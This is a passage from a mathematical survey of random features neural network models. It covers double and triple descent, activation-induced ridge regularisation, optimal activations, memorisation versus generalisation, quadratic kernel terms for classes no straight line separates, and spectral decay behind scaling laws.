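| 10 | 0.044 | 0.261 | 0.219 |
| ∞ | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Mei and Montanari simulated ReLU networks at this ratio of samples to dimensions, with and without noise, and averaged over 20 runs. The results agreed closely with the theory. The theorem takes the sizes to infinity first and then the ridge penalty to zero, but they conjecture that fitting with no ridge penalty gives the same limiting error.

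Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula for ReLU and observed that choosing the best ridge penalty for each width removes the peak in the error, which then falls steadily as the network widens. With ten times as many samples as dimensions and signal-to-noise ratios of 5 and 1/5, they also observed that the lowest error for each fixed penalty (fixed γp/d in their scaling) lies at infinite width. In linear regression, by contrast, the smallest ratio of dimensions to samples was best unless some features were missing from the model.

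The observation about fixed penalties does not hold for every ratio of samples to dimensions. With n = p, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/5 and no ridge penalty, the formula gives an error of 2.48‖β∗‖² for an infinitely wide ReLU network. This is larger than the error of a network with almost no neurons, which predicts roughly 0 and has an error of ‖β∗‖².

### Which source of randomness causes the peak

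Mei and Montanari average the prediction over the label noise alone and call the remaining error bias. By this definition, both bias and variance diverge at d = n. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, also count the random first layer as a source of variance. They attribute the peak at d = n to variance caused partly by the noise and partly by the first layer.

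The formulas show where the two accounts diverge. Suppose we train many networks with different first layers on the same data and average their predictions. With no ridge and d > n, the average is the prediction of an infinitely wide network, whose error E_∞ stays finite at d = n. The whole of the diverging term is then variance due to the first layer. For ReLU with n = 3p, d = 1.1n and σ² = 0.5, the error of 6.64 splits as follows:

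| Averaged over | Error of the average prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 1.48 | 5.16 |
| First layer | 0.19 | 6.45 |

If the labels had no noise, 1.45 of the 6.45 would remain. The other 5.00 comes from the interaction between the label noise and the random first layer, so averaging over either one removes it. A bias-variance decomposition has to assign this interaction to one source or the other.

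The noiseless peak depends on the training inputs as well as the first layer. If we keep one first layer and average the fits over many training sets, the peak also disappears, because the average fit shrinks the coefficients smoothly instead of projecting them onto a random subspace. The peak occurs only when a particular first layer and a particular set of inputs together produce a nearly singular system of equations. In practice, either an ensemble of networks with different first layers or a ridge penalty removes it.

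### The ridge supplied by the activation

At infinite width we can derive the role of φ without the theorem. Let λ = γn/d be the ridge that the penalty adds to the kernel matrix K, and keep it fixed as the network widens. As the linearised kernel showed, the network then performs linear ridge regression on the inputs, with a penalty of (r + λ)/a₁² added to XᵀX. To compare this penalty with the earlier linear theory, rescale the inputs so that each coordinate has variance 1, and divide their Gram matrix by n. The ridge is then

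(p/n)(r + λ)/a₁².

The best ridge for linear regression was (p/n)σ²/‖β∗‖². Write SNR for the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β∗‖²/(σ² + s²). The two ridges are equal when

λ = a₁²/SNR − r.

If SNR is below a₁²/r, this λ is positive and some explicit ridge helps. If SNR is above a₁²/r, the best λ would be negative because the nonlinearity of φ already shrinks the fit too much, so the best permitted choice is 0. Mei and Montanari call this shrinkage self-induced regularisation. The network fits its training data almost exactly as λ goes to 0, so near-interpolation is the best choice within this model whenever the signal is strong enough.

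Their closed form for the critical ratio looks more complicated. With m = n/p, it is

(ω² − ω)/((1 − m)ω + m),

where ω is the negative root of ω² + (mζ² − ζ² − 1)ω − mζ² = 0. The quadratic equation gives ω² − ω = ζ²[(1 − m)ω + m], so the fraction is equal to ζ² = a₁²/r. The critical ratio does not depend on the number of samples. In the proposition that states the result, Mei and Montanari print the two cases the wrong way round, but the surrounding text and the proof have them right.

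The critical ratio is about 13.4 for tanh, 2.75 for ReLU and 1.75 for the sign function. The next table lists errors at infinite width with no ridge penalty, for n = 3p and ‖β∗‖² = 1.

| Activation | a₁²/r | Error at SNR = 10 | Error at SNR = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | infinite | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| tanh | 13.4 | 0.047 | 0.451 |
| ReLU | 2.75 | 0.060 | 0.350 |
| Sign | 1.75 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
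| Best linear ridge regression | – | 0.047 | 0.303 |

At SNR = 1, all of these activations except the absolute value reach 0.303 with the right ridge. At SNR = 10, the linear activation and tanh still reach the optimum, but no positive ridge brings ReLU below 0.060 or the sign function below 0.080. A strongly nonlinear activation is therefore a good default for noisy labels if you don't plan to tune the ridge, but a poor one for clean labels that depend linearly on the inputs.

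### Optimal activations

Wang and Bento (2022), in *Optimal Activation Functions for the Random Features Regression Model*, search for the activation that minimises Mei and Montanari's limiting error. Because the error depends on φ only through a few Gaussian averages, infinitely many functions are equally good, and Wang and Bento pick the simplest.

One of their measures of simplicity is the mean square slope E[φ′(ξ)²]. In terms of the Hermite coefficients this is a₁² + 2a₂² + 3a₃² + …. The squares of the coefficients from a₂ onwards add up to r, so the mean square slope is smallest when a₂² = r and all later coefficients are 0. The simplest activation is then a quadratic polynomial,

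φ(t) = a₀ + a₁t ± √(r/2)(t² − 1).

If one measures simplicity by the mean absolute slope instead, the answer is a straight line that becomes flat beyond certain limits. ReLU belongs to this family, as a line that is flat on one side only. (In the printed formula for the symmetric case, the two limits have changed places.)

The best values of a₁ and r depend on the width. With no ridge and d < n, the best activation is linear, because in the formula above the variance factor d/(n − d) is the same for every activation and the missing share 1/(1 + η) falls as r/a₁² falls. In the linear limit, the missing share is 1 − d/p for d < p and 0 for d ≥ p. With noiseless labels and n > p, the test error is then exactly 0 for all d ≥ p, and the double descent curve disappears, while a ReLU network on the same data still has its peak at d = n.

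With noise, this conclusion needs a correction, because Wang and Bento's linear optimum is a limit of nearly linear activations, taken after the ridge has gone to 0. A nearly linear network still has d independent features, so its variance is σ²d/(n − d) and diverges at d = n. An exactly linear activation has only p independent features when d > p. For n > p, its error is σ²p/(n − p) at every width from p upwards, so it has no peak at d = n.

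Above the interpolation threshold, a nonlinear activation can give the lowest test error. In one noisy example, the nearly linear activation remained best up to d = 5p, and beyond that width the best activation was close to ReLU but not equal to it. At infinite width, the test error is lowest when a₁² = SNR(r + λ), as derived above. Because this condition leaves the scale of φ free, a linear activation with slope √(SNR·λ) satisfies it for any λ > 0, although Wang and Bento remark that a linear activation satisfies their version only for special parameter values. The resulting model is equivalent to linear regression with the best ridge penalty. A nonlinear activation is necessary only if λ = 0.

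Choosing φ is at least as good as choosing λ for a given φ, because a positive λ can only increase the ridge that φ already supplies. The gain may be small. In one of Wang and Bento's examples with a high signal-to-noise ratio, their objective was 0.0220 for ReLU with the best ridge and 0.0217 for the optimal activation. The objective can also include the network's sensitivity, the squared length of its average gradient with respect to the input. Including sensitivity can change the optimal activation from linear to nonlinear, or the reverse.

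All of this assumes that a network can learn only the linear part of the target, which is true in this regime for the targets in the theorem. Wang and Bento suspect that other targets would lead to different optimal activations.

### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

A training set may contain both examples of a general rule and isolated facts that follow no rule, as with regular and irregular verbs. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, model this with Gaussian inputs x. Each label is the sign of w∗·x, for a fixed vector w∗, with probability 1 − ε, and a random ±1 with probability ε. The random labels look like noise to the learner, but the network is scored both on applying the rule to new inputs and on returning the random labels of its training inputs.

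For the squared loss and infinite width, their best ridge for learning the rule is

λ = a₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − r,

or 0 if this is negative. It is the same formula as before. The best linear approximation to these labels explains a share 2(1 − ε)²/π of their variance, and the signal-to-noise ratio is that share divided by the rest. The parts of the sign function that are not linear count as noise, so the ratio is only 1.75 even without any random labels. This happens to be the critical ratio of the sign activation.

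The two goals are compatible when a₁²/r is at most the signal-to-noise ratio, because the best ridge is then 0 and a network with r > 0 and no ridge fits every training label. When a₁²/r is below the signal-to-noise ratio, though, the network shrinks the linear part too much and learns the rule less well. The network achieves both perfect memory and the best possible rule error for the squared loss only when the two ratios are equal. Their equations give the following values for ε = 0.1 and n = 2.22p.

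| Activation | a₁²/r | Rule error, no ridge | Facts forgotten at the best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 10.6 | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| ReLU | 2.75 | 21.2% | 1.3% |
| Sign | 1.75 | 21.0% | under 0.01% |
| Optimal ratio | 1.06 | 20.8% | 0 |

With the best ridge, every activation in the table has a rule error of 20.8%. The lowest error any method could achieve on this problem is 20.1%. Remembering everything raises the error by less than half a percentage point for ReLU, and a larger residual makes this increase smaller. For the hinge loss of support vector machines, Farné and colleagues found no activation that achieves both optima, although the best compromise came close.

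For the squared loss, the rule error falls in proportion to √(p/n), with a constant that does not depend on the activation or the ridge. The error of the best possible method falls faster, in proportion to p/n, so the ratio between the two errors grows with more data. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

They derived their equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. They also tested the trade-off on photographs from CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, using a Gaussian kernel. The rule to learn was how to tell cats from dogs, and pictures of cars had random labels. The trade-off had the same general shape, but the best kernel width with almost no ridge differed from the best width with a tuned ridge. For photographs, a₁ and r no longer determine the errors.

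### A second peak at n = p

So far the width has varied at a fixed sample size. If n grows instead, with d and p fixed and d larger than p, the error can peak twice. d'Ascoli and colleagues call this triple descent. With no ridge and n < d, the variance factor is

v = n/(d − n) + h/(n/p − h).

The term n/(d − n) diverges at n = d. The other term is the variance of the infinitely wide network, which is the variance of linear regression with a ridge of (p/n)r/a₁². This term would diverge at n = p without the ridge, which reduces the divergence to a finite peak near n = p. A larger r/a₁² lowers the peak. The table gives v for d = 10p.

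| n/p | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 9.12 | 9.11 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tanh has a separate peak near n = p, while ReLU has only a steady rise towards n = d. The tanh peak appears only in the variance. When there is little noise, the bias hides the peak because it falls quickly with n in this range. With a noise variance of 5 and ‖β∗‖² = 1, the total error of the tanh network is 7.6 at n = p and 4.4 at n = 3p.

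d'Ascoli and colleagues explain the difference through the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. A regression becomes unstable when its smallest nonzero eigenvalues approach 0, which happens as a random matrix reaches its maximal rank. The linear part of the features reaches its maximal rank at n = p and the noise-like part at n = d. At n = p, the noise-like part props up the small eigenvalues of the linear part, so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum stays away from 0. At n = d nothing plays this role.

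This explains how the peaks respond to the usual remedies. A ridge or an ensemble removes the peak at n = d. The peak near n = p comes from label noise alone, and these remedies have little effect on it because all networks in an ensemble are trained on the same noisy labels and a small explicit ridge adds little to the ridge that r already supplies. But an explicit ridge that is large compared with r would lower this peak too, according to the formula for the very wide limit.

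d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with three layers of weights, all trained by gradient descent on 196-dimensional inputs with noisy labels from another network. The agreement is qualitative, since no exact formula exists for those networks. With photographs as inputs, they saw several peaks at n < p, which they attribute to the unequal variances of the input directions.

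### How the peaks develop during training

Gradient descent reaches the ridge solution only after a long time, and training can be stopped earlier. In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) calculated the training and test errors at every point in training for the same model, with Gaussian inputs and a noisy linear target. They used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

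This is possible because the first layer is fixed, so the output weights follow a linear differential equation. By time t, the fit along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue μ has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−t(μ + c)) of the distance to its final value, where c is proportional to the ridge. The fit therefore converges faster along directions with larger eigenvalues. The errors are integrals of such exponentials over the spectrum and over related densities that involve the eigenvectors. Bodin and Macris obtain these densities by embedding the products of random matrices in one larger block matrix.

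The very small eigenvalues that cause the peak at n = d affect the fit only late in training. At the interpolation threshold, the test error therefore falls to a minimum before rising to the peak, and stopping training near the minimum avoids the peak. The peak at n = p develops in a similar way, but d'Ascoli and colleagues observed that it forms earlier in training than the peak at n = d.

As training continues, the test error of very wide networks can fall in two steps with a long plateau between them. For other parameter values, it falls, rises in a long, low bump and falls again. Experiments with deep networks had already shown such a bump.

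The calculation is not a complete proof, because Bodin and Macris assume that the relevant functions of the random matrices converge to their averages and that Gaussian equivalence applies to them. Their simulations agree with the results.

### Training on derivatives

In some scientific applications, the data include the target's gradient as well as its value. For example, a model of the forces between atoms can be trained on energies and their derivatives. Fitting a network to both values and gradients is called Sobolev training, and Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) study it in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*. For each sample, they use the gradient's components along k random directions, where k stays fixed as the other sizes grow.

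An exact fit must now satisfy n(1 + k) equations instead of n, so the interpolation threshold moves to a larger width. Adding gradient data therefore reduces the error near d = n, where a network trained on values alone does worst, but can increase it near the new threshold.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU network, noiseless data, one gradient direction and about 2.3 samples per input dimension. The target was a smooth nonlinear function of a single projection of the input. Gradient data helped mainly in networks below the interpolation threshold. In very wide networks, it slightly improved gradient predictions but made value predictions worse. For these networks, training on values alone predicted values at least as well as the alternatives in every setting they examined.

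These errors, unlike the others in this section, remain random at infinite size because the target varies along only one direction, and its overlap with a few random gradient directions differs from one draw to the next. The derivation combines the replica method with a form of Gaussian equivalence that is supported partly by numerical evidence. In 100 dimensions, its predictions matched averages over 1,000 simulations.

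## Classes no straight line separates: the activation's quadratic part

In the proportional regime, a random features model treats the nonlinear part of a regression target as noise. In classification, however, a network can separate two classes that have the same mean if their covariances differ enough, even though no linear function of the input tells them apart. Whether it does depends on a₂, the quadratic coefficient of φ. For unstructured inputs, a₂ only added a constant to the kernel matrix K.

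### Two classes with the same mean

Louart and colleagues constructed such a task in 2017. All inputs are Gaussian with mean 0. Half have covariance C₁/p and label −1, and the other half have covariance C₂/p and label 1. C₁ and C₂ have the same trace, so all inputs have nearly the same length, and any two are nearly orthogonal whatever their classes. But tr(C₁ − C₂)² is of order p, so the covariances differ in a large share of directions.

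For inputs of length 1 and Gaussian weights, the Hermite expansion again gives the entries of K. Its linear term averages to 0 for every pair of samples. Its quadratic term averages to a₂²tr(C_aC_b)/p², where a and b are the classes of the two samples. For unstructured inputs this average is the same for every pair, but here it is typically larger within a class than between classes, so K acquires a block pattern. If tr C₁² = tr C₂², the label vector y is an eigenvector of this pattern, with eigenvalue

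a₂² · (n/4p) · tr(C₁ − C₂)²/p.

This number does not vanish in the proportional regime. If it is large enough, K has an eigenvalue outside the main mass of the spectrum, called a spike, and the spike's eigenvector lies close to the label vector. Ridge regression fits the components of the labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues well, so the network can learn the task.

Of the activations whose kernels Louart and colleagues computed in closed form, ReLU, the absolute value and cosine have kernels with a quadratic term when expanded around x_i·x_j = 0, so they can solve the task. The kernels of erf, the sign function and sine have only odd powers, so these activations fail even with infinitely many neurons. (The printed expansion for ReLU has arcsin(ρ) where it should have arccos(−ρ).)

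### The fourth moment of the weights

A quadratic part in φ is not always enough. Louart and colleagues tried the activation φ(t) = 1 − t²/2 with three distributions for the first-layer weights, all with mean 0 and variance 1. If the distribution is symmetric with fourth moment m₄, then

K(a, b) = ¼[2(a·b)² + (m₄ − 3) Σ a_k²b_k²] + terms that depend only on the lengths of a and b.

In the experiment, the first class had variance 1 in half of the coordinates and variance 4 in the other half, and the second class had these variances swapped. Both covariance matrices are diagonal, so the two terms in the bracket have the same class pattern, and their sum averages to (m₄ − 1)tr(C_aC_b)/p². With n = 1,024 and p = 256, the class difference contributes an eigenvalue of 2.25(m₄ − 1). The network had 512 neurons. Predicting 0 everywhere gives a test error of 1.

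| Weights | m₄ | Eigenvalue from the class difference | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 with equal probability | 1 | 0 | always above 1 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 4.5 | below 1 at the better ridge penalties |
| Student-t, 7 degrees of freedom | 5 | 9 | far below the Gaussian case |

The ±1 weights fail because they weight every coordinate equally. For a neuron with weight vector w, the average of (w·x)² over a class with covariance C/p is wᵀCw/p. If C is diagonal, this is a sum of the variances weighted by w_k². With weights of ±1, every w_k² equals 1, so the sum is tr C/p, which is the same for both classes. Other weight distributions emphasise some coordinates over others, and those with heavier tails do so more strongly.

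Louart and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights' moments and recommend heavy-tailed weights, but the failure also depends on the covariances being diagonal. A random rotation of the inputs would make the diagonal entries of both covariance matrices nearly equal, leaving the class difference in the correlations between coordinates. The second term in the bracket would then carry no class information, and all three distributions would give an eigenvalue of about 4.5. Student-t weights therefore help only when the classes differ in the variances of individual coordinates. The theory was also slightly less accurate for these weights, and less accurate still for weights with heavier tails.

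### Sorting activations by a₁ and a₂

Liao and Couillet (2018), in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data*, let the classes differ in both mean and covariance. They centre K, which amounts to subtracting the average hidden-layer output and removes the constant part of φ. For Gaussian weights and inputs of typical length 1, the centred K is then close in operator norm to the centred version of

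a₁²XᵀX + (a₂²/2)V + rI, with V_ij = (‖x_i‖² − 1)(‖x_j‖² − 1) + 2tr(C_aC_b)/p².

The class means enter through XᵀX. The matrix V contains differences in total variance, through the lengths of the inputs, and differences in covariance shape, through the traces. The residual r shifts all eigenvalues equally and does not change the eigenvectors.

Under this formula, activations fall into three groups. Those with a₂ = 0, such as the linear activation, erf, sine and the sign function, respond only to differences in means. Those with a₁ = 0, such as the absolute value, cosine and exp(−t²/2), respond only to differences in covariances. Those with both coefficients nonzero, such as ReLU, respond to both. Leaky ReLUs, which have a different slope on each side of 0, and quadratic polynomials can have any ratio of a₁² to a₂².

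Liao and Couillet tested the sorting on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 8, and on electrical brain recordings (EEG) from healthy volunteers and epileptic patients. They estimated that the two classes of digits differ more in means than in covariances, and that the two classes of recordings differ almost entirely in covariances. They used spectral clustering, which splits the samples into two groups without using labels, according to the samples' entries in the two leading eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix. The table gives the share of samples placed in the correct group, averaged over 50 runs with 32 neurons and 128 samples.

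| Activation | Responds to | Digits | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | means | 87.3% | 69.6% |
| Sine | means | 87.5% | 68.2% |
| erf | means | 86.6% | 67.7% |
| Sign | means | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Absolute value | covariances | 57.8% | 99.5% |
| Cosine | covariances | 57.7% | 99.4% |
| ReLU | both | 82.3% | 91.0% |

The ranking matches the prediction on both datasets, although the mean-oriented activations still do better than chance on the recordings. ReLU is never the best choice here, but it is a safe one if you don't know how the classes differ. In a simulation with four groups, made by combining two means with two covariances, the linear activation and the absolute value each separated the data into only two groups, while ReLU separated all four.

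### Three values in place of a curve

If only a₁ and a₂ matter, a much cheaper function can replace φ. Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet (2021), in *Random matrices in service of ML footprint*, extended the formula to a broad class of activations and used it to design one that takes only three values: −1 below a threshold s₋, 1 above a threshold s₊, and 0 in between. For inputs of length 1 its coefficients are

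a₁ = g(s₊) + g(s₋) and √2·a₂ = s₊g(s₊) + s₋g(s₋),

where g is the standard Gaussian density. (The formulas printed in the paper differ from these and contradict its own value for the sign function, the case s₋ = s₊ = 0.) To match ReLU, one can take s₋ ≈ 0.54 and s₊ ≈ 1.375. The residual is then 0.155 instead of 0.091, which acts like extra ridge.

Tiomoko Ali and colleagues also restrict the weights to three values, 0 and ±1 up to a common scale, so computing the hidden layer takes only additions. They count one bit of storage per hidden-layer output, compared with 32 for ordinary features, though storing one of three values can take up to 1.6 bits.

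On images of the digits 7 and 9, with 1,024 training samples and 50,000 neurons, the three-valued features had virtually the same test error as random Fourier features, even when 90% of the weights were 0, and computation was faster. On a dataset with 418,000 training samples, logistic regression on the three-valued features was about as accurate as on a low-precision version of random Fourier features and used an eighth of the memory. With only 512 neurons, the three-valued features did noticeably worse than random Fourier features. The matching applies to K, which describes an infinitely wide network. In a narrow network, the random first layer adds variance to the test error, and this variance can differ between activations with the same a₁ and a₂.

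According to the theorem behind the method, K also depends on the distribution of the weights only through its mean and variance. This conflicts with the fourth-moment term above, which for a smooth activation adds (a₂²/2)(m₄ − 3) Σ x_ik²x_jk² to K, summed over the coordinates k. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues checked their claim by comparing Gaussian and Student-t weights, but the covariances in that test were multiples of the identity, so the sum was nearly the same for every pair of samples and centring removed it.

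The conflict matters for three-valued weights, whose fourth moment m₄ is 1/(1 − ε) when a share ε of them is 0. If none are 0, m₄ is 1 and the network fails on the 2017 task. The moment rises to 3, the same as for Gaussian weights, when two thirds of the weights are 0.

### The XOR mixture

The classes in the 2017 task differ in variance along many directions, while those in the XOR mixture, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", differ along only two. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) use this mixture in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* to find out when a hidden layer makes such classes linearly separable.

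Each input is x = m + z, where m is the mean of its cluster and z is Gaussian noise with covariance I/p. There are four equally large clusters. The two with label 1 have means ±√(S/p) u₁, and the two with label −1 have means ±√(S/p) u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the squared length of a cluster mean divided by the noise variance in one direction. Both classes have mean 0, so no straight line or hyperplane separates them.

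The class covariances, multiplied by p, are I + Su₁u₁ᵀ and I + Su₂u₂ᵀ. Hence tr(C₁ − C₂)² is only 2S², and the eigenvalue that the class difference contributes to K becomes

a₂²nS²/(2p²).

If n grows in proportion to p and S is fixed, this strength shrinks like 1/p. It stays bounded away from 0 if instead S grows like √p or n grows like p². The exact results of Cranston and colleagues for both cases contain the same expression.

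To locate the spikes of the Gram matrix exactly, they expand φ around the noise:

φ(w·x) ≈ φ(w·z) + a₁w·m + (a₂/√2)(w·m)².

This is the quadratic equivalent. Its last term, the quadratic one, does not appear in the network's linear equivalent. Replacing m by −m reverses the sign of the linear term, which therefore distinguishes the two clusters within a class. The quadratic term does not change, so it is the same for both clusters of a class and can differ between the classes. Cranston and colleagues prove that the approximation error vanishes in operator norm in the proportional regime, for S up to order √n. They assume that the activation has mean 0, mean square 1 and three bounded derivatives. ReLU can be shifted and scaled to meet the first two conditions but not the last, so the theorems do not strictly cover it, although most of their simulations use it.

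### Spikes without labels

The first simulation had 5,000 samples, 15,000 neurons, 15,000 input dimensions and S = 36, with ReLU shifted and scaled as required. Two eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lay outside the bulk. When Cranston and colleagues plotted the samples by their entries in the two corresponding eigenvectors, the four clusters formed separate clouds, with opposite clouds sharing a label. No line separates the classes in this plot or in the input space. Cranston and colleagues prove that the overlap between the label vector and the eigenvectors of all such outlying eigenvalues goes to 0.

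The strengths of the two terms explain the result. Each of the two signal directions contributes an eigenvalue of a₁²nS/(2p), here 4.4, through the linear term, while the label direction contributes 0.0034 through the quadratic term. According to their equations, a contribution must exceed about 1.06 at these sizes to produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

The spikes contain information about the clusters. Squaring the entries of the eigenvectors would reveal the labels, but this requires another nonlinear step after the hidden layer. Spectral clustering with a kernel based on distances between inputs has the same limitation. Two informative eigenvalues separate from the rest if S exceeds 2√(p/n), but neither eigenvector aligns with the labels.

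Spikes can appear even when there is no signal, so an outlying eigenvalue is not in itself evidence that a network has found structure in the data. If a₂ is not 0, the varying lengths of the inputs and weight vectors can produce up to two spikes. Cranston and colleagues show this with pure noise and a shifted and scaled version of cos(αt), using 6,000 samples, 1,000 neurons and 1,000 dimensions. No eigenvalue left the bulk at α = 2, where the quadratic part makes up 30% of the activation's variance, but two did at α = 1.5, where it makes up 67%. These uninformative spikes do not occur if |a₂| is at most |a₁|, as for ReLU.

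### Three ways to make the labels visible

Three changes to this failed setup produce a spike that aligns with the labels. The table lists the sizes that Cranston and colleagues simulated with ReLU.

| Change | n | p | d | S | Spike aligned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 36 | no |
| Stronger signal | 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1,225 | yes |
| Pretrained weights | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 36 | yes |
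| n of order p² | 15,000 | 150 | 20,000 | 6.25 | yes |

Because the label strength grows with S², raising S from 36 to 1,225 multiplies it by more than 1,000, to 3.9. The equations predict that the label spike leaves the bulk at about S = 640, and that at S = 1,225 the squared cosine between its eigenvector and the labels is about 0.88. The label spike is only the fourth largest eigenvalue, so someone who looked only at the top two eigenvectors would miss the labels. The two largest eigenvalues, measured at 153.9 and 153.1, come from the linear term, and their eigenvectors still show four clusters. The third comes from the quadratic term but contains no label information.

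With the activation √(t² + 1) − 1, again shifted and scaled, a₁ is 0 and the two large linear spikes disappeared. No eigenvalue left the bulk at S = 36, but two did at S = 625, and the second eigenvector aligned with the labels.

**Pretrained weights.** Training tends to add a few strong directions to the weight matrix. Cranston and colleagues imitate this by adding a rank-one matrix to the random weights, so that each neuron also receives a small random multiple of the sum of the input's coordinates. The quadratic part of φ makes the square of this sum a feature. In their data, u₂ is the vector with all coordinates equal, so the square averages 1 + S in one class and 1 in the other. At S = 36, the correlation between the square and the labels is 0.90 in absolute value. After they removed the largest spike, which comes from the linear part, the second eigenvector separated the classes.

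The added direction exactly matches one of the two signal directions, so the theorem describes what happens once the weights contain a relevant direction, but not how they would come to contain it.

In a second experiment, Cranston and colleagues trained a 20-layer network for 50 steps to distinguish two classes of photographs, then used its first layer on XOR data with S = 36. Over those steps, the fourth eigenvector went from noise to near-perfect alignment with the XOR labels, even though the network was never trained on XOR data. They suggest that the spikes training creates in the weights strengthen the quadratic term. The choice of signal directions may have helped. If the coordinates are pixels, u₂ corresponds to overall brightness, which varies widely between photographs. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show how much the choice matters.

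**More samples.** For p = 150, there are 11,325 products of two coordinates. With 15,000 samples, the one combination of them that separates the classes can stand out even if the signal is weak. Cranston and colleagues prove that K then has a label spike if

S² > 4√(p(p + 1)/(2n)),

which means S above about 1.9 at these sizes. The Gram matrix inherits the spike if there are enough neurons. The simulation used S = 6.25, a weaker signal than in the first simulation, and produced a single spike aligned with the labels. This was visible only after a projection that removes many other outliers, including one for each of the p linear directions. The projection depends on the inputs and the activation but not on the labels.

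Alignment is a stand-in for learnability in all of these cases. It shows that a linear classifier could use the eigenvector, but the theorems do not give a test error.

### Why tanh fails every time

All three changes strengthen the quadratic term, whose coefficient is a₂. For tanh, a₂ is 0, so there is no quadratic term to strengthen. Cranston and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a strong signal, S = 625, where tanh produced two large spikes and the same four clouds as before. For pretrained weights and for n of order p², they rely on the theory.

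For odd activations, the same conclusion follows from symmetry, without taking any limit. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the network's output changes sign when the input does, whatever the weights in either layer. In the XOR mixture, x and −x are equally likely and have the same label. The output therefore has zero correlation with the labels, and under squared error no choice of output weights does better than predicting 0. This holds at any signal strength, sample size and width, even if the first-layer weights are trained. The argument also applies to erf, sine and the sign function, and to the 2017 task.

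The argument assumes that no constant, called a bias, is added to the input of φ, but most practical networks have biases. Adding a bias of 1 turns tanh(t) into tanh(t + 1), which is no longer odd and has a₂ ≈ −0.19, so neither the symmetry argument nor the condition a₂ = 0 rules it out.

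## Data with a decaying spectrum: how error falls with size

For unstructured inputs, the activation φ gives the kernel a simple spectrum: a constant, p equal eigenvalues from the linear part of φ, and the residual r. Images, sounds and most other measurements have a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones. As n or d grows, a network learns more of these directions, so its error keeps falling instead of settling at a value fixed by the ratios n/p and d/p. Studies of large neural networks have found that the error often falls as a power of the number of samples or parameters, a relation called a scaling law. For random features models, scaling laws can be derived mathematically.

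### The decay rate and the kink in φ

Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the kernel K(x, x′) over the input distribution, and ψ₁, ψ₂, … the corresponding eigenfunctions, so that the average of K(x, x′)ψⱼ(x′) over x′ is μⱼψⱼ(x). The eigenvalues follow a power law if μⱼ is of order j^(−α) for some α > 1.

The effect of φ on α is easiest to see for unit inputs in two dimensions. If θ is the angle between x and w, a ReLU neuron outputs ‖w‖max(cos θ, 0). The Fourier series of this curve contains frequency 1 and all even frequencies, and the coefficient at an even frequency i ≥ 2 has size 2‖w‖/(π(i² − 1)). The kernel's eigenvalues are proportional to the squared coefficients, so they fall as i^(−4). They fall this slowly because the curve's slope jumps where cos θ = 0, and any jump in slope produces coefficients of order 1/i². For tanh and erf, which are smooth, the coefficients fall faster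 than any power of i.

In higher dimensions, spherical harmonics take the place of sines and cosines. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, show that the decay follows from how smooth the kernel is at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, where ρ is the cosine between two inputs. Near ρ = 1, the ReLU kernel is a smooth function plus about 0.15(1 − ρ)^(3/2). According to *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), a term (1 − ρ)^h produces eigenvalues of order i^(−p−2h+1) at degree i, which for ReLU is i^(−p−2). (The rate i^(−p), often quoted for ReLU, belongs to the kernel of wide networks with both layers trained.) There are about i^(p−1) harmonics up to degree i, so for ReLU

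α = 1 + 3/(p − 1).

For the activation max(t, 0)^m, the 3 becomes 2m + 1. For ReLU, the singular terms at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 cancel at odd degrees above 1, and the eigenvalues at those degrees are 0 unless the neurons have biases.

*A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) uses the Taylor coefficients of the kernel in ρ to distinguish polynomial, geometric and even faster decay. On unit inputs, ReLU gives polynomial decay, erf gives geometric decay, and sine gives faster than geometric decay.

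For 784-pixel images, the formula would put α at 1.004, and the power law would hold only at degrees far above 784. In high dimension, the covariance of the inputs is a more plausible source of a power law. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, study Gaussian inputs whose j-th coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−α). For α > 1, they prove that the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel of the inner product x·x′ decay with the same exponent α. For example, the eigenvalues of a quadratic kernel behave like products of two variances, (ij)^(−α), and only about L log L pairs satisfy ij ≤ L, so multiplying the variances barely changes the decay. In this setting, the kernel's shape affects constants and logarithmic factors but not the exponent. The kernels of ReLU and erf also depend on the lengths of the inputs, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

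For α < 1, Wortsman and Loureiro find that the number of samples needed depends on an effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance. With α = ½ and 10,000 coordinates, the effective dimension is about 200.

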